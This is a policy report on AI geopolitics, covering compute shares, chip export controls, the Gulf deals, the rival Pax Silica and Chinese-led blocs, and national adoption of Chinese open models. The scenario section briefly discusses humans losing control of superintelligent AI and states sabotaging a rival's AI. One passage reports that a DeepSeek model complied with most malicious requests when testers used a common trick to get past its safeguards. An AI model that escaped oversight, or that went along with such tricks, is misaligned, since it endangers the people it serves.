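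Today's distribution of compute resembles the second example. The United States accounts for 72% of recent deliveries, so it would have a majority even if China and everyone else combined, although nothing suggests that half the world's compute is the threshold that matters. A middle power is more likely to be pivotal where the leaders are closer together, as they may be in votes on technical standards or in competition for customers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) looks for that kind of influence in South Korea, Singapore and India. It finds three strategies, none of which requires a large share of the world's chips: delaying commitments, aligning with different powers on different matters, and mediating between competing sets of rules.

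A party can also have power because it supplies an input that nobody can replace. Suppose three parties have weights of 60, 39 and 1, and a winning coalition needs both a majority of the weight and the consent of the smallest party, which makes a machine that the others need. The largest party can no longer win alone. It is pivotal in half the orders in which the parties can join a coalition, the smallest party is pivotal in the other half, and the party with 39 has no power. The result would be the same if the smallest party had a weight of 0.01, because its veto depends only on the others having no substitute for its machine.

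A supplier loses its veto when a second supplier enters the market. If the party with 60 can get the machine it needs from either of two makers, that party is pivotal in two thirds of the orders and each maker in one sixth. The original maker's power falls from a half to a sixth, although it still makes the same machine. A veto also only allows its holder to block others. The Netherlands could in principle stop others from making advanced chips, but that would not give it a frontier model.

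### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., AI Scenarios, 2025) considers what these strategies could still achieve if AI could permanently decide the competition. It assumes that no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI. In its scenario, AI systems then automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, so the country with the best AI also improves it fastest and its lead keeps growing. That country eventually gains superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes by every lever of power, and to keep that position indefinitely.

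In the model, one superpower dominates permanently, a trailing superpower attacks before it is too late, or people lose control of the AI, which may lead to human extinction. Middle powers can neither win this race nor stop it on their own. They may therefore ally with one superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager. The bet succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs. For example, if each condition had a 70% chance of being met given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24%.

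A middle power that bandwagons with a state that then gains a decisive advantage in AI could not later switch to balancing against it. Prussia and Austria had both been defeated by Napoleon, but they could still join the coalition that beat him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a decisive advantage could turn anarchy among states into hierarchy. Balancing, as Waltz describes it, depends on anarchy, so in that case it would no longer protect any state.

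The 24% does not show that aligning is a mistake, because a war between superpowers or a loss of control would hurt neutral countries too. A government deciding whether to align has to compare how a winner would treat its allies with how it would treat everyone else, and account for the risk of backing the loser. Most of the dangers in the model are reasons to prevent the race, which is why the same researchers went on to propose a treaty.

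The whole model depends on AI automating research. Once that happens, a country's skill at automated research drives every other strategically important capability. But research also needs experiments, which need chips and electricity, so even very capable automated researchers would have to wait for new data centres or get more out of existing machines. The paper doesn't forecast in detail what happens if progress stalls before research is automated. It does predict that middle powers would still lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated large parts of their economies.

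Even if research is fully automated, the leader's advantage will not necessarily keep growing. Suppose each side's AI has capability *A* and improves at a rate proportional to *A*^φ, with the same constant for both. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows if φ is greater than 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and shrinks if φ is less than 1. Nobody knows the value of φ for AI that improves itself. The formula also leaves out what followers learn from the leader by distilling its models, hiring its staff or stealing its secrets.

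Rivals might also stop the leader by force or sabotage, an idea known as mutual assured AI malfunction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument in three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, China acts to prevent that outcome, and Washington backs down rather than risk a world war. AI Scenarios largely accepts the first two steps but expects the attack to start a highly destructive war. That disagreement matters more than almost anything else in the model for a middle power hosting American data centres.

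The claim about decisive advantage is the hardest to assess because it concerns weapons that do not exist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the arguments for it, including new weapons of mass destruction and a military lead that would hold even against nuclear deterrents. To be safe from retaliation, an attacker would have to find and disable every missile submarine on the first attempt. The model gives little weight to the nuclear arsenals of middle powers because any red line against AI development would be vague, and crossing it would leave them only an all-or-nothing response. This is a good reason to doubt that France could deter a superpower from building superintelligence, but it does not show that the superpower could then attack France safely.

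The model also gives little weight to the leverage of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, on the grounds that superpowers could build their own supply chains in a handful of years. But under its own assumptions, the decisive part of the race could be shorter than that, which makes the delay more valuable. However, the leader would keep the chips it already had, and if those were enough to automate research, cutting off supplies would come too late.

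How a winner would treat its allies is a political question. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses ways for the United States to reassure other countries, such as writing respect for their sovereignty into the documents that guide its models' behaviour, or using hardware to limit what its AI can do. A government with a decisive advantage could later undo many of these measures, so they would be most useful if other states could check them and object while Washington still needed their help.

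The United States currently needs its allies' help. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because its investments reinforce American dominance. Forethought argues that most of the labour, land and other inputs that AI needs to be useful lie outside the United States. Much of the economic gain could therefore go to other countries too, if competition keeps AI companies from taking most of it. This gives allies some bargaining power as long as AI depends on what they supply. If superintelligence could replace those inputs, allies would lose that power and have only the winner's promises to rely on.

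## Chip controls, data centre deals and rival blocs since 2022

Until the autumn of 2022, most governments could buy American chips and sell machinery to China at the same time. The United States has since made that harder. In 2023 China restricted exports of two metals used in chips, and in October 2026 it also proposed controls on AI technology.

### The allies and the chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip that passed data to other chips slowly enough to stay under the rule's speed limit. A year later BIS dropped the speed test, so the A800 needed a licence too. It also extended the licence requirement to more than forty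 other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, to stop them from passing chips on to China.

Under the equipment controls, American toolmakers lost Chinese customers, while ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could go on selling. To close this gap, Washington could ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to act, or it could apply its own law abroad through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American export law to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment and the item is going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. In 2020 the United States used it to stop the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC from producing chips for Huawei. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses some American tools, so the rule can reach almost any advanced chip. A separate test covers foreign products in which controlled American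 parts exceed a set share of the value, usually 25%, and BIS can lower that share to zero for particular machines.

If the Dutch and Japanese governments refused to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, Washington could try to control those exports itself, and American officials would then issue the licences. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but never published it. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July. The Dutch controls, on ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, took effect in September, though ASML could still deliver some of these machines until the end of the year.

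The United States kept pressing the Netherlands and Japan after they joined its chip controls. In October 2023 BIS set the threshold for American parts at zero for some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese plants, so any American part put a machine under American law. The Dutch government introduced its own licences for those machines in September 2024, and ASML went back to applying to The Hague. That summer Bloomberg had reported that Washington was threatening to use the foreign direct product rule if Dutch and Japanese companies kept giving China access to advanced technology. When BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

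The Dutch decision was slow, reluctant bandwagoning. Dutch ministers gave national security as their reason, but much of the country's gain was keeping control of its own licensing. Japan's decision looks more like balancing against a threat, and American pressure pushed the country in a direction it was already taking. Its national security strategy of December 2022 had just described China as the greatest strategic challenge Japan had faced, and the government planned to raise defence spending to 2% of GDP.

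South Korea hedged between the United States and China. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and in October 2022 they got a one-year American waiver to keep equipping those plants. Washington made the waiver open-ended in 2023, then withdrew it in 2025 and replaced it with approval for 2026 only, so the companies would need American permission again to equip the plants after that.

China also put pressure on countries that sided with the United States. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their controls, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require a licence. Beijing did not call this retaliation, but the timing suggests it was.

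### Gulf deals and the country tiers

The UAE was the first Gulf state to give up Chinese suppliers. Its leading AI company, G42, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 G42 had sold its Chinese holdings, and in April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it and took a seat on the board.

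The UAE had earlier resisted American pressure over Chinese technology. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters after Washington pressed it over Huawei's role in its mobile networks. Resisting was harder over AI chips because, unlike with mobile networks, no Chinese company could supply leading ones in large numbers. Saudi Arabia also lacked an alternative supplier. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state-owned electronics investor, said the company would divest from China if the United States asked.

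In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published rules that divided countries into three tiers by their access to AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy the chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Each remaining country got a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the quota covered about 50,000 of them. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security, and approved companies could install more chips under separate limits.

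The tiers split the European Union, with ten members in the top group and seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, under quotas. The European Commission objected the same day, arguing that EU purchases of American chips were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland also complained. These governments lobbied against the rule instead of turning to Chinese chips, and in May the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

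The United States instead bargained with each country separately. In the same week, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE committed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Humain, a new Saudi state company, agreed to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips and ruled out Huawei equipment.

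Deliveries came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain. For G42, that was about a third of the reported yearly figure. A headline on MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) links a later relaxation of chip curbs for the UAE to its support in the Iran conflict. If that is right, the UAE got its chips in return for removing Chinese hardware, investing and providing wartime support. Both Gulf states were bandwagoning with the United States for profit, but only in hardware. Saudi Aramco, for example, was running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its own data centre in early 2025.

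Malaysia tried to keep both American and Chinese AI chips. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced the end of the tiers and warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export law, since Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Six days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend processors. Her office retracted the statement the next day. In July Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

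### Pax Silica

The Trump administration next tried to turn bilateral deals into a group. In December 2025, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore adopted a declaration in Washington. The Netherlands and the UAE attended but did not sign, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Signatories express support for joint work on every stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals to frontier models. They say they will strengthen checks on foreign investment, respond to dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The text contains no quotas, deadlines, penalties or procedure for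 expelling a signatory. It does not name China or bar signatories from joining other groups.

Pax Silica had 24 members by late June 2026, counting the European Union, according to Brookings. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* instead counts 24 countries plus the Union and Taiwan. The Union joined that month, after France dropped its opposition and while Washington was still blocking foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, which suggests that governments put little weight on the promise of access. Brookings argues that suspicious allies keep joining because middle powers have built no framework of their own, so one convened by Washington is the default. For the Union, signing was a form of bandwagoning that required little of it, and the Commission opened its tender for large European data centres the following month. India's membership is better explained as balancing against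 a threat, because it has a disputed border with China.

Bean, a researcher at ORF America, reports few tangible results from the first six months and notes criticism that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico. Most of the projects are small. They include a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and a cargo-checking system in Panama, for which the State Department proposed up to $50 million. The department also said it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

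The group has kept growing nonetheless. Paraguay became the 26th signatory in October, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026), with no projects or funding announced. On 15 November ten members signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups, including one on technology security. The UAE, Qatar and India signed, but the European Union did not. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's official Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle".

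Hosting Pax Silica projects can also provoke political opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation in July 2025 but won no formal approval for it that year. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance in AI. It is legally more ambitious than Pax Silica because governments have to ratify a treaty, not just sign a declaration. Members' obligations and benefits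 are less clear.

The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, which have little prospect of getting American chips, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Georgia and Iran, had signed by the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. On 6 November China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and preparations for full operation were still under way.

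Brazil's signature is weak support for Schweller's prediction that a state under no threat takes the better offer, because Brazil gave up nothing by signing and the organisation has yet to deliver anything. Indonesia's position is closer to a hedge. It helped found the Chinese organisation, but Bean reports that the second phase of the American cargo system is meant to cover Indonesia too.

### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

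Kazakh minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the Chinese-led agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. According to Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, the United States appeals to Kazakhstan because American companies have the advanced chips and the capital. China appeals because it is a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners, and because it offers AI to countries that cannot develop it.

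Both sides have put money behind their offers. Kazakhstan's government signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley", and Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to Associated Press' *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that Kazakhstan produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Cutting trade to punish Kazakhstan would therefore hurt American power companies.

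On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunities in June. The letter described Pax Silica as a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". That condition is much stricter than anything in the declaration that members had signed. The tone had also changed since June, when Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, called it very flexible and "a two-way street" in an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026).

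Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. In October, the department told the Associated Press that a country could not be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. That wording is softer than the draft's because it seems to allow a member to sign China's agreement and then do little. Kazakhstan may be too involved to qualify. The Times of Central Asia has also reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host the organisation's first meeting in Astana.

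Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups when the Associated Press described its position in late October. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica, so its absence is not evidence of a penalty. Washington could apply pressure without expelling Kazakhstan, because sales of advanced AI chips to the country have required an American licence since the October 2023 rule, and officials can delay a licence without explaining why.

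Brookings is more concerned about the draft's wording, which never mentions China, than about Kazakhstan. The phrase "duplicative initiatives" could include a shared AI programme run by Europe, Japan and South Korea. If Washington read it that way, the threat would apply to its closest allies as well as to countries that deal with Beijing.

### The rules of late 2026

Two measures in the autumn of 2026 affect hedging more directly than membership of either group. The American one, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips if they are for a data centre outside China that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese AI companies had been using data centres abroad to rent Nvidia chips that they could not legally import.

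Chinese data centre tenants helped make American chips profitable for countries such as Malaysia. Operators there must now get Washington's permission, drop most of their Chinese customers or do without the newest chips. The operators of Kazakhstan's planned data centres face the same choice, and neighbouring China is their obvious market.

The rule could also weaken the Chinese models that governments might keep as a fallback. Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A government relying on open Chinese models would then fall further behind even if its own policy did not change.

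On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which are still in draft, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, a company would need a licence to install a restricted Chinese model on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use such a model through a website or programming interface, but the developer could cut them off. Models already public would be exempt, and new open releases would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

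A country that has downloaded an open-weight Chinese model could keep it, but the US and Chinese governments can both affect how soon a better model replaces it.

### Who could hedge, for how long and at what price

| Government | What it tried to keep | How long | Price or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Sales of advanced lithography machines to China | About 11 months after the American controls | Lost sales, in exchange for control of its own licensing |
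| UAE | Chinese and American AI hardware | About 16 months after the American controls | Chinese hardware and holdings, and investment in the United States |
| South Korea | Memory plants in China | Since October 2022 | American permission, granted for one year at a time for 2026 |
| Malaysia | Huawei and Nvidia AI chips | One day | A public retraction |
| Kazakhstan | Membership of both groups | Since July 2026 | Warnings, but no announced penalty by late October |

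These differences depended less on a country's size than on whether it needed something that only Washington could license, and whether punishing it would also have hurt American companies. Malaysia has more people than the Netherlands and the UAE combined, but it hedged for the shortest time. South Korea's Chinese plants supply memory to the world market, and Kazakhstan supplies uranium for American reactors. The UAE had money, but its plans depended on chips it could buy only from the United States.

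Hedging was also easier with some kinds of Chinese ties than with others. States gave up Chinese AI hardware quickly, while Aramco could run a Chinese model and Kazakhstan could join a Chinese organisation with little immediate penalty. But the evidence from Kazakhstan covers less than five months, and neither group has yet asked it for much. The list also omits governments that hedged without attracting attention, so it probably makes hedging look harder than it is.

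Aligning with Washington was also risky, because the United States could change its policy after its allies had accepted losses to support it. In 2025 it required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Dutch and Japanese chip-equipment makers got no comparable relief from the controls that Washington had asked their governments to adopt.

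## Which countries adopt American and Chinese models

South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration and is the second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions, after the United States. Yet almost half the AI models that its developers published in the first eight months of 2026 build on Chinese ones. Most people use AI through a company's website or app, while developers often download an open-weight model and modify it, so statistics about one group can give a wrong impression of the other.

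### National usage

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 16.3% of the world's people used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, at 28.3% of its working-age population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of people aged 15 to 64 by March 2026 at 70.1% in the UAE, 63.4% in Singapore and 47.8% in France. Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised usage data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses one all day, and the national totals don't show whose model people used.

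Microsoft also estimates market shares for one developer, China's DeepSeek. It put DeepSeek's share in late 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. These figures are weak evidence that people prefer DeepSeek, because American services are restricted or hard to get in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Few people in Belarus or Cuba use AI. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that DeepSeek does well in many places where it is the default chatbot on Huawei and other Chinese phones. Few people chose DeepSeek in North America, Europe, Israel and South Korea, where they can easily choose an American chatbot.

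African countries are a better test, since many of their users have access to both American and Chinese models. Microsoft puts DeepSeek use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions, and attributes this to DeepSeek's free chatbot and its promotion with partners such as Huawei. Estimates for single countries are much less reliable. Microsoft estimates that only 8.7% of working-age Kenyans used generative AI in early 2026, according to iAfrica. But a GWI survey, published by DataReportal in July 2025, found that about 42% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the previous month, the highest share of any country surveyed. About half of Kenyans are offline. Even if none of them used ChatGPT, the survey would imply a national figure of around 21%, more than twice Microsoft's. Online surveys tend to reach heavy internet users, so the true figure may lie between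 the two. An American chatbot could therefore lead in Kenya even though DeepSeek is used more in Africa than elsewhere.

### Downloads and derivatives

Chinese developers lead in downloads of open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. China had overtaken the United States only in the summer of 2025, and most of its lead came from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

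A download here is any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, far more than a ministry that copies a model once to serve a million citizens. The count also records only the developer's home country, so it doesn't show where the downloads came from. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads of models whose size is known, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026).

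Derivatives, which are models made by modifying an existing one, are better evidence of adoption because making them takes some work. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The totals depend on how derivatives are defined. Earlier in 2026, Hugging Face (2026) found 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. In August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026), while Hugging Face's own count that summer was 151,448 (quoted by Constellation Research).

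A third measure is actual use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese models accounted for 72.7% of the text processed by the most popular open models in January 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and tend to care about price. The data exclude use under direct contracts with developers, such as a bank's contract with OpenAI.

Scientific papers are one of the few sources that show where a model's users are. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, excluding passing mentions. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on one model family, 37% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China, after adjustment for research field. The share for papers with no visible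 link to China was 0.3% in 2023. Another 18.5% of these papers used other open models in 2026, and about 72% used closed ones. These figures are uncertain because about 60% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen had no usable data on their authors' countries and were excluded. Still, researchers outside China seem to use Chinese models far less than the download counts suggest.

### South Korean developers and companies

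The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea counted 1,845 derivative models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Moon (2026) reported in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* that 49.3% of them were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American models and 14.9% on Korean models. In 2023, the American share was 79.5% and the Chinese share was 1.2%.

The same study surveyed 102 companies, and none reported using Chinese AI. But 14 of the 57 individual developers whose public code it examined worked with Chinese models (李 and 唐, 2026, *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*). Managers may not know what their engineers use, or may not want to admit it, since 80% of the companies were worried about data leaks. Many derivatives are also experiments that no company deploys. The Hugging Face count excludes private models and Korean firms' use of closed American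 ones, so it does not show that half of Korean AI is built on Chinese models.

Chinese models are attractive partly because of their price. Lee (2026) reported in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* that they cost about a thirty-fourth as much per unit of output as comparable top models, but about a quarter as much over a full benchmark run. If output made up most of the bill, the Chinese models must have produced roughly eight times as much text to finish the same tasks. Quality matters too, and open models reach comparable scores two to five months after the best closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). In one web design test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at less than a tenth of the price per unit of output.

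### AI Singapore and Qwen

Singapore's government has been more open about using Chinese models. It pays for SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, as part of a S$70 million programme. The minister Tan Kiat How said in his opening remarks at the SEA-LION Summit 2025 that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". AI Singapore, the national programme that develops it, takes a foreign open-weight model and trains it further on regional languages.

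TechNode (2025) reported in November that the programme had switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen. The new version is built on Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba provided technical support and said the model had been trained on another 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the evaluation. Alibaba Cloud said the model can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

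AI Singapore's SEA-LION now has versions built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, the Swiss model Apertus and Alibaba's Qwen, as Thian explains in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. AI Singapore also publishes its training data, so it can train another base model on the same material if Alibaba stops releasing Qwen.

AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* is built on a newer Qwen model and keeps Qwen's tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces before the model reads it. Gemma splits text differently and has a different internal structure, so engineers cannot simply copy the improvements across and would have to repeat the training to switch to it. Each new version built on Qwen also depends on what Alibaba has released by then. Singapore can change suppliers, but it still needs a good base model from abroad.

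### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Most national restrictions on DeepSeek have targeted its app and online service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Days later Australia told government agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices, though citizens could still use them. South Korea halted new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy terms. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores because it sent personal data to China unlawfully.

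The Czech rules of July 2025 made the clearest distinction between DeepSeek's own services and its open models. The national cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products and the government barred them from state offices, but the warning exempted open DeepSeek models run locally without contact with the company's servers. These restrictions are therefore poor evidence of which countries reject Chinese AI. A Korean developer, for example, could keep building with DeepSeek's weights during the months when new users could not install the app.

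### Hosted models and open weights

When a tax office sends a request to a hosted model, the supplier checks the account, runs whichever version it currently offers and returns an answer. The office never has a copy of the model, so if the supplier withdraws it, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026, the office keeps only its own data and instructions. The supplier also decides when the model changes. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they complained.

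With open weights, the office downloads the model once and runs it on its own chips in the building. The developer doesn't see the office's requests and cannot switch the model off. Many organisations instead run the open model on servers rented from a cloud company, which can cut them off.

| | Hosted by the developer | Open weights on a foreign cloud | Open weights at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the requests | The developer | The cloud company | Only the operator |
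| Who can stop the service | The developer or its government | The cloud company or its government | Nobody abroad, while the hardware lasts |
| Who chooses the version | The developer | The customer, from published models | The operator, from published models |
| What remains after a cut-off | Data and instructions | The weights, if the customer kept a copy | The whole system |

The hardware needed to run a model domestically depends on the model's size. At four bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. The largest Chinese open model of the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, or about 1,390 gigabytes at the same precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing that model would take at least 18 of them, and serving a whole country would take far more. A government that runs a large Chinese model on Nvidia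 chips depends on China for new versions of the model and on the United States for more chips.

People who run a downloaded model are also responsible for dealing with its flaws. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but outsiders can repeat such tests because the model's weights are published. A company that hosts a model can fix a weakness for all its customers overnight, whereas someone running a downloaded copy has to find out about the weakness, then install a corrected version or train the problem away.

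Owners can also change how a model answers political questions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. But owners can correct only what they notice, and they rarely know what a model was trained on. None of the sixteen open releases that Mozilla examined for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full account of its training data. The problem extends beyond Chinese models. Most global models get their safety training in English, and users can sometimes get harmful answers by asking in another language, which is why AI Singapore has built its own filter for Southeast Asian languages, as Thian reports.

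### When adoption becomes alignment

Adopting a country's models is usually a poor sign of political alignment with it. A Korean company can run China's Qwen on Nvidia chips, even though ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) describes a dilemma between America's most advanced chips and China's cheaper open models. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American companies published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Price, quality and access are enough to explain most of these choices.

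A choice of model can become political later if the supplier's government or a rival government attaches conditions to it. An industry official quoted by Lee worries that sanctions on one country's models, or a sudden change of licence, could disrupt Korean companies that have built services on them. Excluding a supplier is also a political choice. South Korea eliminated Naver Cloud from its national model programme because the company had used parts of Qwen.

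Developers change models quickly while they are experimenting. The share of new derivative models based on Meta's models fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, and average engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks, according to Hugging Face. Switching is harder once a public service depends on a model. A hospital that has tested a diagnostic tool on one model must test it again on another, and its engineers may have to rewrite the software around it. Alibaba sells cloud services as well as making Qwen, so a customer that uses both has to replace both at once to leave Alibaba.

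How hard it is to move a service to another model depends more on whether the customer has kept its own training data, tests and engineers than on the model's nationality. A ministry that has all three can replace Qwen with Gemma with some work. If it relies on its supplier for them, it may be unable to leave that supplier, whether American or Chinese, even if it has never signed an agreement resembling an alliance.

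## Chokepoints in the chip supply chain and what they can buy

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that customers cannot quickly replace them. American AI data centres depend on several chokepoints, most of which are controlled by companies in Europe and East Asia. Some researchers think the companies' home governments could use that position to secure access to frontier models.

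### From wafer to AI chip

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan, from thin discs of silicon called wafers. A machine, usually from Tokyo Electron, coats each wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer. After dozens of such rounds, TSMC packages the finished processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough for the processor to keep computing.

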